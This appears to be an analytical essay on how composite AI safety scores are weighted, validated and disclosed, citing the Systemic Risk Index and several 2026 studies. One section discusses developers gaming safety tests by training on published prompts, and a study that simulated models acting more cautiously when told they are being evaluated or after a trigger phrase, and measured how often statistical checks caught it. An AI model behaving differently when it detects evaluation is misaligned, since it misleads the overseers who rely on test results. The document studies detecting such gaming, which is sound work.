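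These studies measured what doctors recorded, so some of the decline may reflect poorer record-keeping. The scheme also provided 20 to 25 percent of practices' income at first, while a safety score affects a developer only through publicity, sales or regulation. Doctors kept doing much of the work after the payments stopped. Three years later, about 64 percent of Scottish patients with diabetes had a recorded foot check, compared with 80 percent in 2013–14. Developers also have other reasons to prevent their models from helping with chemical weapons, including the law. Removing a test from a composite probably weakens the incentive to work on what it measures, but doesn't eliminate it.

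A pass mark can restore part of the incentive without putting the test back in the average. P's developer would have to raise P's result on D from 84 to 95 percent before the composite ranked the model. Improvement above the mark does not raise the composite. A geometric mean rewards improvement at every level, and rewards it most for the lowest score. With equal weights, raising a score of 0.1 by one point adds nine times as much as raising a score of 0.9 by the same amount. For scores of 0.84 and 0.88, the difference is only about 5 percent.

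### Gaming a heavily weighted test

Haupt and colleagues assume that a gain on an item is worth the same to society however the developer achieves it. But a developer can raise its score by training on the published prompts, or by teaching a model to refuse anything that resembles them. The more weight a test has, the more a developer benefits from doing this, and the less informative the result is about the model.

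Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this problem for decisions such as bank lending. In their model, a measured result is

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here $\eta$ is the true quality that the decision-maker wants to know, $\gamma$ is a person's or firm's ability to game the measure, $m$ is how easy the measure is to manipulate, and $\beta$ is how strongly the decision depends on it. For a safety composite, $\beta$ corresponds to the test's weight. If $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, the correlation between the result and the true quality is

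$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + m^2\beta^2}}$$

Raising a test's weight therefore lowers its validity. Gaming distorts the ranking when some developers are better at it than others, for example because one company has a large team of specialists and another has none. If every developer gamed the test equally, all the results would rise together and the ranking would not change.

Suppose $m = 1$, both averages are zero, and the builder uses $\beta x$ as the estimate of a model's true quality.

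| How the builder sets the weight | Weight $\beta$ | Correlation with true quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the test | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Re-estimates after each round until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Keeps the weight estimated before any gaming | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The last row shows a builder who estimates validity on a panel of existing models, publishes the weights and never checks again. In this example, the composite score becomes no better than one that ignores the test. Re-estimating on new models recovers most of the loss. Committing to a slightly lower weight does better still, but the builder has to resist raising it later. At a weight of 0.59, re-estimating on the new data would give 0.74, and adopting that weight would bring back more gaming.

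Developers' manipulation of scores is a reason to shrink weights even if the builder knows every coefficient exactly, so it is separate from the estimation error in small panels. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, so it supports shrinking the weights but not by any particular amount. They also assume that manipulation has no value. If some of the effort developers put into raising their scores makes models safer, the best weight is higher than the model implies.

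Gaming can make a score useless or worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes mathematical results about choosing the system that scores highest on an imperfect measure. The outcome depends on how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the gap between the goal and the measure. Choosing higher scores keeps helping if extreme gaps are rare compared with extreme values of the goal. If extreme gaps are much more common, the highest scores mostly reflect the gap, and choosing still higher scores can reduce true quality.

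Testers can detect some kinds of gaming. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* simulated gaming with a hidden instruction telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the extra caution applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase, the model gave an improbable pattern of answers, passing hard items and failing easier ones. A statistical check caught 90 percent of the weakest-category cases and 97 percent of the trigger-phrase cases, at a setting that also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models.

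The check caught only 35 percent of cases in which the model was more cautious on every item, because such a model looks like one that is simply stricter. Comparing the result with an earlier ability estimate for the same model raised detection to at least 94 percent for all three kinds. But a newly released model has no earlier estimate, and the study did not test models that a developer had trained to evade the checks.

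## How to disclose a composite score that has not been validated

Most builders publish a composite before anyone has checked it against a criterion. Readers then see a name, a number and a rank, and may take them for a measurement even if the builder only meant to summarise test results.

### How a composite comes to look like a measurement

Calling an average of four refusal tests a "safety score" suggests that it measures safety, though nobody has established that the two are related. The name "average of four refusal tests" describes only the calculation. The choice of name matters because few readers look further. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work for test specialists, most people outside the field remember test scores and how someone explained them, and don't think about the models or theories behind them.

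Decimals and letter grades make a composite score look precise. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes the Systemic Risk Index, a website that rates AI models and their developers on 19 public benchmarks in four risk categories. Its published overview gives xAI 59.6 points out of 100 and Z.ai 59.3, where higher means safer. If each of the index's 1,188 items scored either 0 or 100, a model's score near 60 would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of 0.3 means very little. The site's fifteen letter-grade bands appear to be about 6.7 points wide, but scores only 0.2 points apart can get different grades. Anthropic gets a B+ overall for 73.5 and a B on cyber offence for 73.3.

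Readers can also mistake weights for findings. A scoring sheet for AI companies' risk management, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, gives three criteria for outside testers weights of 33, 33 and 34 percent. The extra point presumably just makes the weights add up to 100, but a reader could take it as a judgement that the third criterion matters slightly more.

Even weights derived from data may have nothing to do with validity. Caperna and Papadimitriou, in *Assessing the statistical quality of Composite Indicators*, give the example of the European Skills Index, which weights its three parts at 30, 30 and 40 percent instead of a third each. This balances how much each part influences the total, but it doesn't make the index better at predicting anything outside it.

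### How readers interpret the scores

Two small studies from 2026 offer some evidence. In one, the Systemic Risk Index team let 21 volunteers explore its website freely and then asked them to rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to knowing what the score meant, but only ten did for knowing what it does not represent. Twelve rated the site highly for helping them see that a total isn't enough to call an organisation safe.

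The difference between twenty and ten is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 21 people. But the volunteers were a convenience sample, and they rated their own understanding instead of being tested on it, so some of the ten may have been wrong about the score's limits. The website already lets users open each category to see its benchmarks, so the survey suggests that many readers remain unsure about a score's limits even when the details are available.

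In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, most of which rank capability. All eight distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough aid when choosing a model. Five wanted separate results for different tasks, and some asked for confidence intervals. One said they didn't understand what a score of 68 or 72 percent meant on MMLU, a well-known knowledge test.

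These were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, most or all from one university's network, so they were probably more sceptical than a typical buyer or journalist. Neither study compared readers who saw a disclaimer with readers who didn't, so neither shows whether caveats change what people conclude. A builder could test this by showing two versions of a results page to different people. If a clearer page raised the share of readers who understood the score's limits from 50 to 70 percent, about 190 participants in total would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

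### What to publish

| What the builder publishes | The misreading it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| The claim, the intended use and the uses to avoid | The score measures safety in general and can clear a model for release |
| Each test's validity coefficient with its interval, panel and criterion, or "not estimated" | Someone has shown that every test predicts real behaviour |
| The weighting rule, the reason for it and the date the builder fixed it | The weights come from evidence of validity |
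| Every removed test, with the reason and each model's result | The score covers every hazard the builder examined |
| Rankings under equal weights, validity weights and removal | A model's rank depends only on the model |
| The result on each test, beside the total | A good total rules out a serious failure |
| Who ran the tests, on which model versions and when | The results are independent and current |

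For a test with no validity estimate, the words "not estimated" need to appear in full, because a blank cell looks like an oversight and a zero looks like a finding that the test is unrelated to the target property. Where there is an estimate, the reader needs to know the criterion as well as the interval, because a correlation of 0.5 with misbehaviour in real conversations is much stronger evidence than the same correlation with another benchmark.

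The date when the weights were chosen matters because a builder who tries several sets can often find one that suits a favoured model. A public record of the weights from before testing began would rule this out. If the builder chose the weights after seeing the results, the choice may still be reasonable, but readers should know about it.

A removed test's results may be wrong if it was removed because a judge model mislabelled the replies, but they may be sound if it was removed because the panel was too small to show a significant link. The builder should therefore keep publishing the results unless the scoring is faulty, and in that case explain the fault.

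Builders should also state which direction counts as better on each test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a correlation of −0.56 between models' abilities on TruthfulQA and on AHB, a benchmark about harm to animals. Models that look safer on one tend to look less safe on the other, and an average of the two hides this.

Component results belong beside the total because, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out, a composite can't certify that a system meets a safety requirement.

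### How much the ranking depends on the rule

The OECD handbook recommends that index builders recompute the index after changing each debatable choice, including which indicators to use and how to scale, weight and combine them. They should then publish the range of ranks that each country could plausibly have. Few builders do this, according to the handbook.

The scoring sheet on the Future of Life Institute's site contains enough detail to try it. One part rates five companies on how well they identify risks, using 12 criteria in three groups. Known risks and risk modelling (working out how a hazard could lead to harm) each count for 40 percent, and the search for unknown risks counts for 20 percent. The last two columns below are recalculated from the sheet's scores.

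| Company | Published weights | Equal weights for all 12 criteria | Risk modelling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 33% | 23% | 8% |
| Anthropic | 28% | 18% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 16% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| xAI | 5% | 3% | 8% |

Equal weights lower every score but leave the order unchanged. Removing the risk-modelling group takes Meta from first place to a tie for last. A builder who changed the weights but never removed a group would therefore call the ranking stable, even though Meta's position depends on one group of criteria. The sheet gives no reasons for its weights, so a reader can't judge whether risk modelling deserves its 40 percent weight.

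Some positions in the Systemic Risk Index don't depend on the weights. In the published overview, Anthropic has the highest score in all four risk categories and Mistral the lowest, so any set of positive weights would leave them first and last. The order of xAI and Z.ai is much less certain. The index averages the four categories equally, which puts xAI ahead, but xAI falls behind if the average omits either cyber offence or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. With randomly drawn weights, xAI would come out ahead only about 56 percent of the time, so listing the two as tied would be more honest.

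A model's rank can hold steady even when its score changes a lot. The Systemic Risk Index rewrites each prompt in several ways and places it in a simulated workplace. Users can view a model's average score over these versions or its worst-case score, which uses only the lowest score on each item. Across 18 models, switching to the worst case lowers scores by 14 to 37 points but moves no model more than two places. Llama 3.1 8B drops from 72.4 to 35.8 but falls only from 11th to 13th. Part of the drop is automatic, because the lowest of several noisy scores can't be higher than their average. Readers comparing models would reach similar conclusions from either score, but a reader who took 72.4 as an absolute level of safety would think the model much less safe after seeing 35.8.

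Grouping the tests also sets their weights, often without anyone noticing. Caperna and Papadimitriou examined an index of countries' digital development with three indicators in one group and six in the other. The index gives each group half the total weight, while a direct average of all nine indicators would give the second group twice the weight of the first. Here the indicators agreed so closely that the choice changed the correlations by less than 0.03, but safety tests often agree much less.

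### Existing guidance and whether it binds anyone

The OECD handbook covers most of the table above. It recommends that builders define what the index measures, document their choices, test how those choices affect the results, and break the total down into its parts. It states that there is no objective way to set weights, and accepts subjective ones if the process is transparent.

The handbook also recommends that index builders compare an index with outside measures, which is the step closest to a validity check. Its example, the Technology Achievement Index, correlates at about 0.69 with income per head across OECD countries, but the handbook notes that this doesn't show whether technology makes countries rich or rich countries buy technology. The handbook's recommendations are not binding, and the OECD describes an earlier version as the views of its authors, not an official position.

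The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helped write the handbook, also audits indices. Caperna and Papadimitriou did a preliminary audit of the digital development index at the invitation of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They checked for missing data, extreme values, and indicators that correlate below −0.3 with the others or hardly correlate with the total. They concluded that the index was reliable and had good statistical coherence.

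That conclusion is about how well the parts of the index fit together. The auditors didn't compare the index with an outside outcome, so a similar audit of a safety score would not establish its validity. The audit might also wrongly flag some tests. A formative composite can properly include a test of chemical-weapons help that barely correlates with the other tests, so if an auditor flags such a test, the builder should explain why it is included rather than remove it.

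Psychologists and educators have had formal guidance on this for decades. The American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies jointly publish the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). *A validity-driven approach*, a medical paper on low back pain, reproduces its rules on interpretation. Under these rules, test developers should give a rationale and summarise the evidence for each interpretation and use they recommend, and define whom the test suits and what it is meant to assess. If nobody has investigated a common interpretation, developers should say so and warn users against relying on it. For a composite called a safety score, the common interpretation is that a higher score means less harm.

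According to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), which covers an older edition of the *Standards*, developers who weight test items differently should document how and why. If they estimated the weights from data, the sample should be large enough and represent the people who will take the test. A panel of 20 related models would probably be too small and too unrepresentative. The *Standards* are professional guidance for testing people, and AI developers have no duty to follow them.

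For AI benchmarks, the closest equivalent is BenchmarkCards, a voluntary template for documenting a benchmark's purpose, methods, data and limitations. Each card describes one test, so a composite needs a separate account of its weights and removed tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) builds on an automated version of the template and adds who reported each score, whether anyone else reported it, and which risks the benchmark relates to. The risk labels are only meant to draw readers' attention and aren't used to calculate any score. The formula for flagging scores reported by several parties counts records rather than parties, so two records from the same developer could wrongly trigger the flag.

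Binding law is less specific than the guides above, none of which legally obliges an AI developer to publish a composite's weights or validity coefficients. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess systemic risks, but the Systemic Risk Index team notes that the Act doesn't specify which technical tests provide meaningful evidence.

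### Disclosures in practice

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) compared how often twelve models complied with harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The main text reports the results separately. An appendix gives a composite score, labelled "descriptive only", for readers who want a single number.

The composite is a geometric mean of four sub-scores: the jailbreak success rate, the share of confused replies, the rise in success when jailbreak prompts replace plain ones, and the gap between a model's results on cybercrime and on requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. Pal states that the success rate and the rise correlate at 0.996, so the composite counts nearly the same thing twice. This disclosure is valuable because readers can't easily work out the overlap from the sub-scores' names, but dropping one of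 the two would have removed the double counting.

Pal also discloses that the scaling depends on which models are in the study. On each sub-score the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0, and a single 0 makes the whole composite 0. Llama-3.2-1B scores about 20, but with the same behaviour it would have scored 0 if the study had left out Qwen2.5-0.5B, the weakest model, because Llama-3.2-1B would then have had the highest jailbreak success rate. Pal is less careful in naming the score, calling it a "Composite Safety Score" although it includes the share of confused replies, which the main text treats as a sign of unreliability, not safety.

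*Yuvion LLM* is a report by a security laboratory at Alibaba on its own models. In an appendix note, the laboratory tells readers to consider the composites together with the results on each benchmark. But the figure on the first page summarises the evaluation in four panels, and the laboratory's largest model comes first in all of them. The laboratory built the tests for two of the panels itself, and a third is an in-house composite that includes business tasks. The caveat belongs in the figure's caption, because someone who sees only the figure will see the ranking but not the note.

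The Systemic Risk Index shows more of its method than either of these. Users can see which benchmarks feed each category, follow links to the original papers, and change how strongly a model's capability affects the total. The team writes that matching benchmarks to legal risk categories involves judgement, and that the site doesn't certify any model as safe.

The team did validate parts of the process. Its two judge models agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A human reviewer found that 83 percent of a sample of rewritten prompts still tested the original harm, though the figure for manipulation was only 67 percent. These checks support the grading and the prompts, but they don't show that a model with a higher score causes less harm in real use. Readers could easily misunderstand the word "validated", so a builder who uses it should always name what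 was checked and against what.

### A model disclosure

Suppose a team gives 24 models four tests, for jailbreaks, privacy, harassment and chemical weapons. Real chats provide a criterion for the first three, but requests about chemical weapons are too rare in them to give an estimate. The table shows four of the models, with results in standard deviations from the panel average and ranks among these four.

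| Model | Jailbreaks | Privacy | Harassment | Chemical weapons | Rank, equal weights | Rank, validity weights | Rank, significance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −1.0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| L | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| M | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| N | −0.3 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The validity weights leave chemical weapons at 25 percent and divide the rest in proportion to the three coefficients. The significance rule removes privacy and harassment, and keeps chemical weapons because there is no estimate to judge it by. If the team had treated "not estimated" as a failure, only the jailbreak test would have remained, and K would have ranked first despite the worst result on chemical weapons. The team could publish this note with the table:

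> The Four-Test Average is the plain mean of four standardised test results. It does not estimate harm in real use and should not be used to approve a release. Across 24 models, the correlation with safe behaviour in real chats was 0.48 for the jailbreak test (95% interval 0.10 to 0.74), 0.31 for privacy (−0.11 to 0.63) and 0.12 for harassment (−0.30 to 0.50). It was not estimated for chemical weapons. Some models are related, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show. The team chose equal weights on 3 March, before testing. It removed a bias test because the test's judge misread correct answers; details appear below. Model M ranks fourth with equal weights, but third under one of the other two weighting rules in the table and first under the other. Model L stays in the top two under all three. The total should be read with the four separate results.

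### Unread caveats and published weights

Many readers will never see such a note. A journalist may copy the ranking into a headline, and a buyer may see only a screenshot. The survey of the Systemic Risk Index gives this worry some support, since half the volunteers didn't report a clear understanding of the score's limits even after using the site.

Builders can show a composite score's limits alongside the score, where people already look. They can give the score a plain name, use whole numbers and tied ranks, and clearly show any failure on a critical test. Screenshots are more likely to include these than a footnote. The full note is still worth publishing because the few people who will use it, such as auditors and rival testers, can recompute the ranking and challenge it in public. But if a builder expects people to treat the total as proof of safety despite the note, it is better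 to publish only the separate results.

The other common objection to publishing the weights is that developers can see which test to game. That risk is real, but the weights are hard to keep secret. With four tests, anyone who has the component results and totals for four models can usually recover the weights by solving four equations. To hide them, the builder would also have to withhold the component results or the totals, and readers would lose far more than developers would.

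Protecting the prompts is more useful than hiding the weights. Developers who know that jailbreaks count for 40 percent can still do honest work on jailbreaks, but if they have the exact prompts, they can train a model to refuse those and little else. The Systemic Risk Index publishes its method and leaves results on the original public prompts out of the total, because models may have memorised them. Its rewritten versions are a partial defence, but some no longer test the same harm. A builder who still worries about the weights can deposit them with an outside party before testing and publish them with the results. This stops developers from preparing for the weights in the current round, though they will know them in the next round unless the builder changes them.
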